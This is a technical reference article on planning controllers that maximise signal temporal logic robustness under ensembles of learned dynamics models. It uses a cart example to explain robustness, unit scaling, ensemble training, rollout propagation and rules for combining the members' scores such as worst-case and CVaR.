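# Signal temporal logic control with ensembles of learned dynamics models

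## The problem: one requirement, several learned models

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on real-valued quantities that change over time, such as a robot's position, a room's temperature or the gap between two cars. For example, an STL formula can require a robot to reach a zone within four seconds without passing a certain limit on the way. A recorded or predicted trajectory either satisfies the formula or violates it. STL also assigns the trajectory a signed number, called its robustness, that measures how far it is from the boundary between satisfying and violating the formula. Controllers can use robustness as an objective. They predict the trajectories that different sequences of actions would produce and choose the sequence whose predicted trajectory has the largest robustness.

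Prediction requires a dynamics model, a function that gives the next state from the current state and the action. Engineers derive this model from physics when they can. When they cannot, for example because the tyres slip or the arm is soft, they fit one to data, often as a neural network. A fitted model is least reliable where data are scarce, and a plan that satisfies the formula with a good margin under the model may have no margin on the machine. Training an ensemble, a set of several models of the same system, gives some protection. The predictions of these models, called members, agree where the data determine the dynamics and tend to differ elsewhere. A planner can look for actions that satisfy the formula under all or most members.

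### What a formula contains

A signal is a function from time to the state of a system. The running example is a cart on a straight track, whose state is its position x in metres. The time step is one second, so a signal from 0 to 4 seconds consists of five positions.

The smallest unit of a formula is a predicate, an inequality on the state at one time. Any predicate fits the form μ(s) ≥ 0, where μ is a real-valued function of the state s; x ≥ 4, for instance, becomes x − 4 ≥ 0. The connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨) combine predicates, and three temporal operators stretch them over an interval of time:

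- F[a,b] φ, "eventually": φ holds at some moment between a and b from now.
- G[a,b] φ, "always": φ holds at every moment between a and b from now.
- φ U[a,b] ψ, "until": ψ holds at some moment between a and b from now, and φ holds up to that moment.

*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes STL as an extension of linear temporal logic, an older language for specifying software in which the basic statements are either true or false. STL adds real-valued functions with thresholds, and explicit time intervals.

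The requirement on the cart is F[0,4](x ≥ 4) ∧ G[0,4](x ≤ 6). The cart must reach the 4-metre mark within four seconds and must not be beyond 6 metres at any point in those four seconds. Evaluating this formula requires four seconds of signal. Nested operators require a longer signal because their upper bounds add up. *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Raman, Donzé and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of G[0,10] F[1,6] φ, which requires 16 time units of signal. To compute a complete score, a planner has to predict at least as far ahead as the formula requires.

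### Robustness, and why its sign decides

The definition of robustness follows the structure of the formula. Write ρ(φ, s, t) for the robustness of formula φ on signal s at time t. In the form that Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, use, with "or" written out as well, the rules are:

- Predicate: ρ(μ ≥ 0, s, t) = μ(s(t))
- Not: ρ(¬φ, s, t) = −ρ(φ, s, t)
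- And: ρ(φ ∧ ψ, s, t) = min( ρ(φ, s, t), ρ(ψ, s, t) )
- Or: ρ(φ ∨ ψ, s, t) = max( ρ(φ, s, t), ρ(ψ, s, t) )
- Eventually: ρ(F[a,b] φ, s, t) = the maximum of ρ(φ, s, t′) over t′ in [t+a, t+b]
- Always: ρ(G[a,b] φ, s, t) = the minimum of ρ(φ, s, t′) over t′ in [t+a, t+b]
- Until: ρ(φ U[a,b] ψ, s, t) = the maximum, over t′ in [t+a, t+b], of min( ρ(ψ, s, t′), the minimum of ρ(φ, s, t″) over t″ in [t, t′] )

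Suppose a model predicts that the cart will pass through 0, 1.5, 3, 4.6 and 5.2 metres.

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position x (m) | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| Margin for x ≥ 4, i.e. x − 4 | −4 | −2.5 | −1 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Margin for x ≤ 6, i.e. 6 − x | 6 | 4.5 | 3 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

"Eventually" takes the largest margin for x ≥ 4, which is 1.2. "Always" takes the smallest margin for x ≤ 6, which is 0.8. "And" takes the smaller of these, so the robustness is 0.8. The highest possible robustness for this formula is 1, which a trajectory reaches when its farthest point is at 5 metres, midway between the two thresholds.

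Implementations of "until" can differ on whether the inner minimum includes the switching moment. Either convention is fine, but scores from the two are not comparable. For example, (x ≤ 5) U[0,4] (x ≥ 4) requires the same trajectory to stay within 5 metres until it reaches the 4-metre mark. The best moment to switch is at 3 seconds, where x ≥ 4 has a margin of 0.6 and x ≤ 5 has a margin of 0.4. The rule above includes that moment, so the score is 0.4. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kapoor, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh, 2020) leaves it out, which gives 0.6.

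A positive score means that the trajectory satisfies the formula, and a negative score means that it violates it. This follows from how the score is computed. A predicate with a positive margin is true. "And" and "always" take a minimum, which is positive exactly when all its arguments are positive. "Or" and "eventually" take a maximum, which is positive exactly when at least one argument is positive. "Not" changes the sign. In *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, Fainekos and Pappas (2009) proved this link between sign and satisfaction for metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL.

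A trajectory with a margin of zero may satisfy or violate the requirement. The predicates x ≥ 4 and x > 4 have the same margin, so a cart whose farthest point is exactly 4 metres scores 0 on both, although it satisfies only the first. Controllers handle this case by convention. For example, *Robust Temporal Logic Model Predictive Control* (Sadraddini and Belta, 2015) counts zero as satisfaction.

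The size of the number matters more to anyone who distrusts the model. Fainekos and Pappas showed that if a signal has nonzero robustness ε, every other signal that stays less than |ε| away from it at all times has the same truth value. So if the cart's real position differs from the predicted one by less than 0.8 metres at every step, the real trajectory also satisfies the formula, whatever caused the difference. A robustness margin is thus an allowance for model error, and the remaining problem is to find out how large it must be for the learned models.

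The robustness score can understate how far a signal can move without violating the requirement. Fainekos and Pappas give the example of a signal that stays at 0 and must always lie either between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. Together the ranges cover everything from −2 to 2, so the signal could move by almost 2 and still satisfy the requirement, but the score is only 1 because each range taken alone leaves a margin of 1. This error is on the safe side, but the gap between samples is a more awkward problem. Sadraddini and Belta caution that a formula that is true at the sampled times may not hold for the continuous motion, and a cart could in principle overrun 6 metres and come back within a single second. Fainekos and Pappas address this by bounding how far the signal can travel between samples and requiring a robustness larger than that bound.

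### When the predicates have different units

The perturbation guarantee depends on μ being a distance in the state space, as x − 4 is. Rewriting x ≥ 4 as 10x ≥ 40 multiplies its margin by ten without changing the cart's behavior. This is harmless with one predicate, but when several predicates use different units, their scaling determines which one sets the overall margin.

We can add a third requirement, G[0,4](T ≤ 80), which limits the cart's motor temperature T in degrees Celsius. If the motor peaks at 79.1 °C, the temperature margin is 0.9, and the minimum over all three requirements is still 0.8, from position. A plan that peaks at 40 °C gets the same score. Since the position margin can never exceed 1, temperature has no effect on the score until the motor is within one degree of its limit. If position is measured in millimetres instead of metres, its margin becomes 800, and temperature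 almost always determines the score.

In *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic*, Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to the standard semantics of STL, in which each predicate's margin has the units of the quantity it compares, so a minimum or maximum over mixed units has no direct physical meaning. Engineers who search for inputs that make a system fail its specification call this the scale problem. In *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019) describe how speed in km/h and engine revolutions per minute mask each other's contribution to robustness.

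The same problem arises in learned control. In one experiment, Kapoor and colleagues balance a pole on a cart under the formula G(|x| < 0.1 ∧ |θ| < 12°), where x is the cart's displacement and θ is the pole's angle. They note that the score cannot exceed 0.1, the most that position allows. If the angle is measured in degrees and the cart is centred, the pole can lean to 11.9° before the score drops. In radians, the threshold is about 6.3°. The choice of unit alone therefore changes how upright the optimiser must keep the pole to get the maximum score.

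Dividing each margin by a tolerable deviation for that quantity fixes this problem. With 0.5 metres for position and 5 degrees for temperature, the predicates become (x − 4)/0.5 ≥ 0, (6 − x)/0.5 ≥ 0 and (80 − T)/5 ≥ 0. The hot plan now has a position margin of 1.6 and a temperature margin of 0.18, so it scores 0.18 and ranks below a cooler plan. A score of 1 means that every requirement the plan relies on has at least one tolerable deviation of slack. Dividing by a positive number never changes a sign, so the same trajectories satisfy the formula, but their ranking changes. The divisors are therefore part of the specification, and an engineer should set them before training or comparing any models.

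Chalupa and colleagues suggest normalising by known operating bounds instead. These are easy to look up, but a wide operating range does not make a large error acceptable. Where the margin has to absorb model error, it is better to divide by a tolerable deviation. Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, normalise all signals to the range from −1 to 1 and replace the minimum and maximum with types of average, so that every part of the formula affects the score. Their score is one of several modified versions that suit numerical optimisers better than the exact one.

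### Planning with a model that came from data

In model predictive control (MPC), the controller observes the current state, uses a model to search for the best sequence of actions over a finite horizon, and applies only the first action. It then observes the new state and searches again. Raman and colleagues explain that discarding the remaining actions protects against modelling errors, since each new observation corrects the starting point of the next plan.

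Tumova and colleagues distinguish three ways to use STL in control: finding any behaviour that satisfies the formula, minimising a quantity such as energy use subject to satisfying it, and maximising the degree of satisfaction, or robustness. Maximising robustness is useful in practice because it still finds the behaviour that violates the formula least when none can fully satisfy it.

Replanning corrects the state but not the model. Suppose the model overestimates the cart's brakes. Every second, the controller starts from the cart's true position and computes a plan that would stop the cart in time if its brakes were as strong as the model predicts. By the time the observations make the overrun obvious, it may be too late to prevent it.

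A prediction can be wrong because the system is noisy or because the data don't show how the system behaves. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic. Gusts of wind, for example, create noise by pushing the cart about, so the same actions from the same starting point end in different places on different runs. More data give a better estimate of this scatter but don't reduce it. For an example of epistemic uncertainty, suppose the track tilts slightly beyond 4.5 metres and none of the training runs went that far. The cart may behave the same way there every time, but the data don't show how, and a handful of runs past that point would largely settle the question.

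*Learning Soft Robotic Dynamics with Active Exploration* (2025) uses an ensemble of learned models, treating each member as a plausible account of the dynamics given the data so far. The method starts several networks from different random parameters, trains each to minimise squared prediction error, and uses their disagreement to measure epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance of the true dynamics. As data accumulate, the members should converge on the same prediction. Some experiments support this expectation, but members can also agree on a wrong answer, so their spread needs checking against the real system before anyone relies on it.

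Much of the work on STL under uncertainty is about disturbances instead. Sadraddini and Belta assume that the matrices of a linear system are fully known and that an unknown disturbance stays inside a known bounded set. Their controller satisfies the formula for every disturbance in the set, as long as its optimisation problem remains feasible. Tumova and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle planner that searches for the largest set of currents under which the vehicle can still meet its specification. Neither approach covers the cart on the unexplored stretch of track, because nobody has data from which to bound its behaviour there.

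Kapoor and colleagues learn the dynamics with a single deterministic network. They argue that predicting the mean next state is enough because much of the noise in their test systems does not vary with time. This is a reasonable argument about noise, but it does not address uncertainty about the dynamics that comes from having limited data. That uncertainty may have been small in their case, because they trained in simulators, where data are easy to collect, and used 2,000 trajectories each for tasks such as driving a car up a hill and moving a robot arm to a target. A team with forty runs of a real machine could not count on it being small.

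### One action sequence, M models, M scores

Let u = (u₀, …, u_{H−1}) be a sequence of H actions and f₁, …, f_M the members of an ensemble. Starting from the observed state, each member applied repeatedly to its own predictions yields a trajectory s_m(u), called a rollout. The formula then gives each rollout a robustness:

r_m(u) = ρ(φ, s_m(u), 0), for m = 1, …, M.

The planner has to choose one u on the strength of M numbers. The actions are common to all members, since the real cart will receive only one set of commands and nobody knows in advance which member, if any, describes it. Here is what three invented members might predict for the same push:

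| Member | Predicted positions (m) | Margin for reaching 4 m | Margin for staying within 6 m | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1.5, 3, 4.6, 5.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B | 0, 1.4, 2.7, 3.9, 4.3 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| C | 0, 1.6, 3.3, 5.1, 6.2 | 2.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

A planner that used only member A would accept this push, but under member C the cart overruns the limit. A gentler push that shortened all three final positions by 0.25 metres and changed little else would give scores of 0.95, 0.05 and 0.05. The cart would then satisfy the formula under every member, though only just under B and C. If the push were much gentler than that, the cart would no longer reach the 4-metre mark under member B. To search over pushes automatically, a planner needs a rule that combines the M scores into a single objective, such as the lowest score, the mean, or the average of the worst few.

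The same STL formula can score every ensemble member's rollout. Raman and colleagues evaluate STL on individual runs of a system, and the definition of robustness does not depend on whether a run came from a physical model, a neural network or a sensor log. The formula can also score the real trajectory afterwards, which makes predicted and actual margins directly comparable. Probabilistic variants of STL, by contrast, put probabilities inside the predicates, so their formulas apply to a distribution over states and cannot be evaluated on a rollout alone.

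This convenience depends on the formula's variables meaning the same thing in every member. Fainekos and Pappas use an "observation map" to tie each symbol in a formula to a set of states, and an ensemble needs one such map that is valid for all its members. This is easy to get wrong with neural networks. The network in Kapoor and colleagues, for example, predicts the change in state rather than the state, and trains on data rescaled to zero mean and unit standard deviation. Its raw output is not in metres, so a program has to undo the rescaling and add up the changes before it can check x ≤ 6. If members are trained on different datasets, the program has to use each member's own means and standard deviations. Members can also have different time steps. The interval [0,4] is in seconds, so it covers five samples from a member with one-second steps and nine from a member with half-second steps.

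### Where the parts came from

STL was introduced in 2004 for monitoring, which means automatically checking whether a simulated or measured signal has the properties its designers wanted. The signed score came a few years later. Fainekos and Pappas developed theirs for metric temporal logic in a 2009 article that extends their earlier work, and STL had its own quantitative semantics by 2010. These scores were intended mainly for testing, but a controller can also maximise them, because they rise as a trajectory gets safer.

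Raman and colleagues took that step by translating STL formulas into mixed-integer linear constraints, which standard optimisation software accepts, and solving the resulting problem inside an MPC loop. They tested it in simulation on building heating and ventilation and on regulation services in a small electricity grid. Their formulation assumes the controller can observe the full state and knows outside disturbances in advance. Sadraddini and Belta relaxed the second assumption by requiring only that the disturbances be bounded, and Kapoor and colleagues replaced the given model with a learned one.

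Some later work on unknown dynamics does not use a dynamics model. *Signal Temporal Logic Compliant Co-design of Planning and Control* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a library of short motions that the robot can reliably perform, and estimates how long each takes to cover a given distance. A planner then combines the motions into a path that satisfies the formula.

Ensembles of neural dynamics models were developed separately, in reinforcement learning, where the objective is usually a sum of rewards. Kapoor and colleagues cite that work but do not adopt it. Literature searches up to December 2026 found very little work combining STL planning with such ensembles, and no published controller that trains a neural ensemble on resampled data and maximises the exact STL robustness of its worst member. The controller described in this reference is therefore partly a combination of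 existing methods. Researchers have tested STL planning with a single learned model and ensembles as a measure of model uncertainty, but good results for each do not establish that the combination works.

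## Training the models and rolling them forward

An ensemble is trained on a log of transitions, each consisting of a state, the action the controller took there and the state one time step later. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) collected their first transitions with a random controller. They then trained an ensemble, planned with it, added the new transitions to the log and trained again. Their method, probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling (PETS), maximises a sum of rewards, but an STL planner can build its ensemble in the same way.

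### From logged runs to ensemble members

Mistakes in the log are easy to miss. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, found two when rebuilding a published model of a four-legged robot. The data file joined ten episodes end to end without marking the joins, so 352 of the 9,961 training windows spanned two episodes. This did no measurable harm. The evaluation code also paired each state with an action from one step too early, which raised the published model's one-step error by 55%.

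Researchers commonly train the network to predict the change in state, because over a short step the next state is almost the same as the current one. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, do this and also apply layer normalisation, which rescales the features inside the network to a fixed size. This limits the change the network can predict in one step, so a rollout can drift from its starting point by at most that limit times the number of steps. Without layer normalisation, the predicted states on one of their benchmarks began to blow up after about ten steps.

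Some of the data must stay out of training. Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, set aside a tenth of their 31,250 recorded segments of robot motion for validation and kept every segment whole. Consecutive states are nearly identical, so splitting the data by individual transitions would put near-copies of the training data into the validation set and make the model seem more accurate than it is. They computed the means and standard deviations for rescaling from the training segments only. Computing these once, before any resampling, is the simplest way to ensure that all ensemble members use the same units.

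The ensemble members must differ from one another, and different random starting weights are one source of variation. Chua and colleagues add a second by training each member on a bootstrap sample, which they create by drawing N transitions with replacement from a log of N. Some transitions are drawn several times and others not at all, so each member is trained on about 63% of the distinct transitions on average.

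Whether resampling is worth the lost data depends on how much data there is. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) reports good results from random starting weights and shuffling alone, with every network trained on all the data. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) suggest in *Deep Ensembles* that this works because networks with different starting weights tend to learn quite different functions, while popular approximations to Bayesian inference explore variations on a single function. *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024) warns that resampling can make an ensemble worse than a single network trained on all the data.

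The case for resampling is strongest when data are scarce. *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022) compares 50 networks that share one set of training targets with 50 that each have freshly simulated targets. With fewer than 5,000 data points, most of the variance between networks came from the randomness of the data, which different starting weights cannot reproduce. Forty runs of the cart, at four seconds each, yield 160 transitions, far below 5,000.

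With so few runs, resampling whole runs may be better than resampling single transitions. Suppose only two of the forty runs went past 4.5 metres, supplying four transitions there. If five ensemble members each draw 160 single transitions, the chance that at least one member draws none of those four is about 8%. If they each draw forty whole runs, it is about 50%. A member trained without data from that stretch of track is the one whose predictions there are most likely to differ from the others', and the planner needs that disagreement.

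### Noise inside each member

In PETS, each member is a probabilistic network. It outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every state variable, so σ can account for noise and the spread of the members' means for ignorance of the dynamics. For one variable with true value y, the training loss is

(μ − y)²/σ² + log σ².

A small σ makes the first term large when the prediction is inaccurate, and a large σ makes the second term large, so the loss is smallest when σ² equals the typical squared error.

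A small change to this loss makes the network underestimate the noise. The code that Singh examined draws a sample from the predicted distribution and penalises its squared distance from y. On average that penalty is (μ − y)² + σ², which is smallest at σ = 0, so training pushes σ towards zero. On synthetic data with known noise, the network's σ was 22 times too small with the sampled loss and close to correct with the original one.

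Chua and colleagues compared probabilistic and deterministic networks, singly and in ensembles, on four simulated control tasks. Ensembles of probabilistic networks did best on every task except balancing a pole on a cart, and single deterministic networks did worst. Probabilistic ensembles are still a standard design, and Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026) call them particularly successful in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*. However, σ cannot replace the disagreement between members because, as Chua and colleagues caution, it takes arbitrary values for inputs unlike the training data.

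The number of robustness scores an STL planner has to combine depends on how it rolls the models forward. Each ensemble member yields one rollout and one score if the planner propagates only the means, and several of each if it also samples the noise.

### Dropout and Gaussian processes

Dropout can produce many dynamics models from one trained network. During training, it switches off a random selection of the network's units at each pass. If this continues at prediction time, each pattern of switched-off units, or mask, defines a slightly different model. In *Improving PILCO with Bayesian Neural Network Dynamics Models*, Gal, McAllister and Rasmussen (2016) replaced the Gaussian processes in their earlier controller with Bayesian neural networks, because Gaussian processes could not handle tasks that need many trials. *Practical Probabilistic Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023)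 combines dropout with the trajectory sampling of PETS, and one of the STL controllers described later also uses dropout to estimate uncertainty.

The drawback of dropout is that the spread depends on the dropout rate, which the engineer chooses. Zymla and colleagues measured how much ten passes through a network disagreed when predicting two steps ahead. After the same amount of initial training, the disagreement was 0.083 at a dropout rate of 0.1, 0.179 at 0.4 and 0.385 at 0.8. They preferred an ensemble for this reason. Dropout makes sense when there isn't enough memory or training time for several networks, if the engineer tunes the rate against held-out errors.

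A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel sets how strongly the function's values at two inputs are correlated, and conditioning on the data favours functions that fit them. Each sample is a complete candidate for the dynamics, so it can serve as an ensemble member, and a planner can draw any number of them. Gaussian processes do well with little data. In the experiments by Chua and colleagues, one slightly outperformed PETS at balancing the pole.

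The Gaussian process also required too much computation to run on their other three tasks. The computation needed for exact fitting grows with the cube of the number of transitions. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) reviews many faster approximations, including an iterative solver that usually reduces the growth to the square. Common kernels also assume smooth dynamics, which suits a cart on a track better than a robot whose feet strike the ground. For a small, smooth system with a few hundred transitions, a Gaussian process is a serious alternative to an ensemble, and some STL controllers with a permitted probability of failure use one.

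*On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (Hewing, Arcari and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways to draw a consistent rollout from a Gaussian process. The exact method conditions each new step on the values already sampled in the same rollout, and its computation grows with the cube of the horizon. The approximate method draws a whole function at once, as a random weighted sum of fixed basis functions, after which each step takes the same amount of computation. Ten basis functions were enough for the paper's small examples, but complex applications typically need hundreds or thousands.

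### Training on one step or on many

A model that is accurate one step ahead can be useless after a hundred steps, because each prediction becomes the input to the next. One-step training always starts from a recorded state, so the network never trains on inputs that contain its own errors. Rollout training feeds the network its own predictions for several steps and computes the loss over all of them.

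Singh compared one-step training with rollout training on the robot data, holding out each of the ten episodes once. At 368 steps, about seven seconds of motion, the error after one-step training was 5.9 times as large as after rollout training, which had the lower error on all ten episodes. The ratio is so large partly because one-step training failed altogether at this horizon, with predictions on two held-out episodes that were worse than always guessing the average state. For predictions one step ahead, one-step training was slightly better on short stretches of data, though the episodes were split six to four.

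Longer training rollouts are not always better. Zymla and colleagues trained five-member ensembles on rollouts of 8 steps, of 32 steps, and of an adaptive length. The adaptive method ends a training rollout early when the members' disagreement passes a threshold, so rollouts lengthen as the model improves.

| Training rollouts | Error over 32 steps | Error over 160 steps | Computation relative to 32-step training |
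|---|---|---|---|
| 8 steps | 0.274 | 0.458 | −66% |
| 32 steps | 0.314 | 0.429 | (baseline) |
| Adaptive | 0.288 | 0.389 | −72% |

The model trained on 8 steps was the best of the three over 32 steps and the worst over 160. An engineer should therefore choose between training schemes by their held-out error at the horizon the formula requires. That horizon is four steps for the cart, but 500 for a ten-second requirement on a robot sampled 50 times a second.

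Ni and colleagues train on single steps but use rollouts of 64 to 512 steps. They rely on layer normalisation, and they stop a rollout when the ensemble members disagree more than they do anywhere in the training data. An STL planner can also use layer normalisation, but it cannot simply stop rollouts early, because part of the formula would then have no states to evaluate. The planner would have to reject the plan or use predictions that the disagreement suggests are unreliable.

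### How many members, and what they share

Chua and colleagues found five members sufficient in all their experiments, and Zymla and colleagues also use five. Ni and colleagues got better results with more members. They trained control policies inside ensembles of 5, 20 and 100 members, and the average score on twelve simulated locomotion datasets rose from 65.9 to 71.6 to 80.1. On nine datasets with narrower coverage, the average score rose less, from 59.8 to 60.3 to 64.7. Nobody has run this comparison for worst-member robustness, which adding a member can lower but never raise.

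A planner must also run every ensemble member each time it replans. Testing 1,000 action sequences over 40 steps takes 200,000 network evaluations with five members and four million with a hundred. Graphics processors can run many of these in parallel, but a controller that must act within milliseconds may not have time to run them all.

Sharing layers between ensemble members reduces the number of parameters to train. Zymla and colleagues use one recurrent network to summarise the recent history of states and actions, and attach five small output networks, or heads, each trained on a separate bootstrap sample. In the similar model that Singh studied, all five members shared 89% of each member's parameters, and five fully separate networks needed 3.5 times as many parameters in total. However, the heads can disagree only about information that the shared layers pass on. If those layers discard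 a feature of the state that matters on the tilted stretch of track, none of the heads can use it. The measured spread is indeed smaller relative to the error than with separate networks. Separate networks are the better default for a system as small as the cart, because training five of them takes little computation.

### Keeping one member for the whole rollout

PETS represents the uncertain future by a set of particles, which are simulated copies of the system that start from the same state and receive the same actions. Particle p moves according to

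s_{t+1} ~ f_{b(p,t)}(s_t, a_t),

where b(p,t) is the member that predicts its next step. Chua and colleagues tested two rules for choosing the member. In the first, TS1, each particle draws a new member at random at every step. In the second, TS∞, it keeps the same member throughout. They used 20 particles and five members, which under TS∞ gives four rollouts per member if the particles are shared out equally. TS∞ also allows the planner to separate the two kinds of uncertainty: the variance among one member's particles comes from noise, and the variance between the members' averages comes from ignorance of the dynamics.

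Drawing a new ensemble member at every step is still the usual choice in reinforcement learning, according to Frauenknecht and colleagues. Ni and colleagues instead fix one member per rollout. In *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write an objective for each version. The first is the expected return when a new model is drawn at every step, and the second is the return under each model, averaged over models. They adopt the first, though their algorithm also works with the second. In the PETS experiments, the choice of propagation method mattered little compared with the choice of model.

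Those experiments maximised a sum of rewards, and a temporal formula is more sensitive to the difference. The expected sum of rewards depends only on the distribution of states at each time, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. Robustness takes minima and maxima over the states of one trajectory, so its expected value also depends on which states belong to the same trajectory.

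Suppose a steady push moves the cart 0.9 metres per second under a slow member and 1.6 under a fast one. The cart must still reach 4 metres within four seconds and stay within 6. Under the slow member it ends at 3.6 metres and never reaches the mark. Under the fast member it ends at 6.4 and overruns. Both score −0.4. If each step draws one of the two members at random, there are 16 equally likely sequences of members:

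| Fast steps out of four | Final position (m) | Robustness | Share of sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 | −0.4 | 1/16 |
| 1 | 4.3 | 0.3 | 4/16 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 6/16 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 0.3 | 4/16 |
| 4 | 6.4 | −0.4 | 1/16 |

Fourteen of the 16 rollouts satisfy the formula, and the average robustness is 0.475, even though the push fails under both members. This happens because redrawing the member lets a slow step cancel a fast one. The real cart's motor does not change strength every second, so its error would accumulate in one direction.

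Hewing and colleagues show the same effect in a system that follows x_{k+1} = 0.95x_k + θ plus noise, where θ is an unknown constant with standard deviation σ. In the long run, uncertainty about θ contributes a standard deviation of 20σ to x. If a simulation redraws θ at every step, the contribution is only about 3.2σ.

Frauenknecht and colleagues appear to find the opposite, that redrawing makes rollouts spread too widely. They compare the rollouts with the random variation of the real system, whereas Hewing and colleagues compare theirs with all uncertainty about the trajectory, including the unknown constant. Both results follow from treating ignorance as noise, which adds randomness that the real system does not have and hides how far a persistent error could move the system. The second effect matters more for an STL planner meant to protect against model error.

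Keeping the member fixed throughout a rollout can miss some possible behavior. The real cart might behave like the slow member on the level track and like the fast one on the tilt, and no single member's rollout would show that combination. A planner that samples gusts and other real noise should still redraw the noise at each step while keeping the member fixed.

### Why averaging the states first fails

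With one rollout per member, averaging the predicted positions before scoring them can hide a violation that every member predicts. Suppose a vehicle must stay in a corridor, G(|y| ≤ 0.5), where y is its lateral position in metres. One member predicts that it will drift to y = +1 and the other to y = −1. The margin is 0.5 − |y|, so both rollouts score −0.5. The averaged trajectory stays at y = 0 and scores +0.5, so the planner would accept a plan that leaves the corridor under both models.

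The error reverses if an obstacle blocks the middle of the road and the requirement is G(|y| ≥ 0.5), with margin |y| − 0.5. Both models now predict a safe pass, one on each side, and both predicted trajectories score +0.5. The averaged trajectory goes straight through the obstacle and scores −0.5, so the planner would reject a plan that works under both models.

The direction of the error depends on the formula. Staying in the corridor means y ≤ 0.5 and y ≥ −0.5, and the robustness of an "and" is a minimum. A minimum of linear functions is concave, so its value at the average state is at least the average of its values at the individual states. Averaging the states can therefore overstate a plan's score but never understate it when the formula consists of linear predicates joined by "and" and "always". The reverse holds when the formula uses only "or" and "eventually", because a maximum of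 linear functions is convex. Most useful formulas mix the two kinds of operator, as the cart's does, and the error can then go either way.

The same problem can arise inside the rollout. The robot model that Singh examined feeds the members' average prediction back into all of them at every step, so no member has its own trajectory to score. *Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure* (2026) replaces the members' predictions at each step with a single Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance. This avoids sampling members and preserves how much they disagree, but not how their predictions are distributed. For the two predictions at +1 and −1, the matching Gaussian has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It gives the vehicle a 38% probability of being inside the corridor, although neither member predicts that it will be there.

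## Combining the members' scores: worst, average or lower tail

The rule that combines the members' M scores into a single number can reverse the ranking of two plans.

### Four rules

For an action sequence u, let r₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ r₍M₎ be the members' robustness scores r₁(u), …, r_M(u), sorted. Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk also depend on a tail share α, the fraction of members counted as the lower tail.

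- Worst-member robustness: r₍₁₎, the lowest score.
- Average robustness: (1/M) Σ r_m(u).
- Value-at-risk (VaR): r₍k₎ with k = ⌊αM⌋ + 1, the highest score that at least a share 1 − α of the members reach.
- Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR): the mean of the αM lowest scores.

When αM is not a whole number, a more general formula defines CVaR:

CVaR_α(u) = the maximum over z of [ z − (1/(αM)) Σ max(z − r_m(u), 0) ].

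With five members and α = 0.3, αM is 1.5, so the lowest score gets full weight and the second-lowest gets half. CVaR equals the average score when α = 1 and the worst member's score when α is 1/M or below.

VaR and CVaR come from finance, where they measure costs and a high value is bad. Papers on control therefore apply them to −r. The definitions above reverse the sign, so a higher value is better under all four rules. Papers also differ in how they state the level. In *Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024), CVaR at level 0.05 is the mean over the worst 5% of outcomes. *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses level 0.95 for the same quantity. Anyone who mixes up the two conventions will average over the worst 95% of outcomes instead of the worst 5%.

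### Two plans for the cart

Suppose five members predict how far a cart will go under two plans, a firm push (A) and a gentler one (B). The cart must reach 4 metres without passing 6, so its score is min(p − 4, 6 − p), where p is its peak position in metres.

| Member | Peak under A (m) | Score of A | Peak under B (m) | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 4.4 | 0.4 |
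| 3 | 4.9 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 0.9 | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 6.3 | −0.3 | 4.9 | 0.9 |

Plan A is nearly ideal under four members and overruns the limit under the fifth. Plan B satisfies the formula under all five, usually with less margin. The better plan depends on the rule:

| Rule | Plan A | Plan B | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.70 | 0.50 | A |
| CVaR, three worst (α = 0.6) | 0.50 | 0.37 | A |
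| CVaR, two worst (α = 0.4) | 0.30 | 0.35 | B |
| Worst member | −0.3 | 0.3 | B |
| VaR (α = 0.2) | 0.9 | 0.4 | A |

Under CVaR the two plans tie at a tail share of 44%. Plan B is better below that and plan A above it.

VaR at α = 0.2 does not depend on the lowest of the five scores, so Plan A would still get 0.9 if the fifth member predicted that the cart would run on for 30 metres. CVaR would fall, because the lowest score is part of the mean. CVaR is therefore the safer objective, since an optimiser using VaR could gain margin under most members by making the predicted failure under the remaining one worse.

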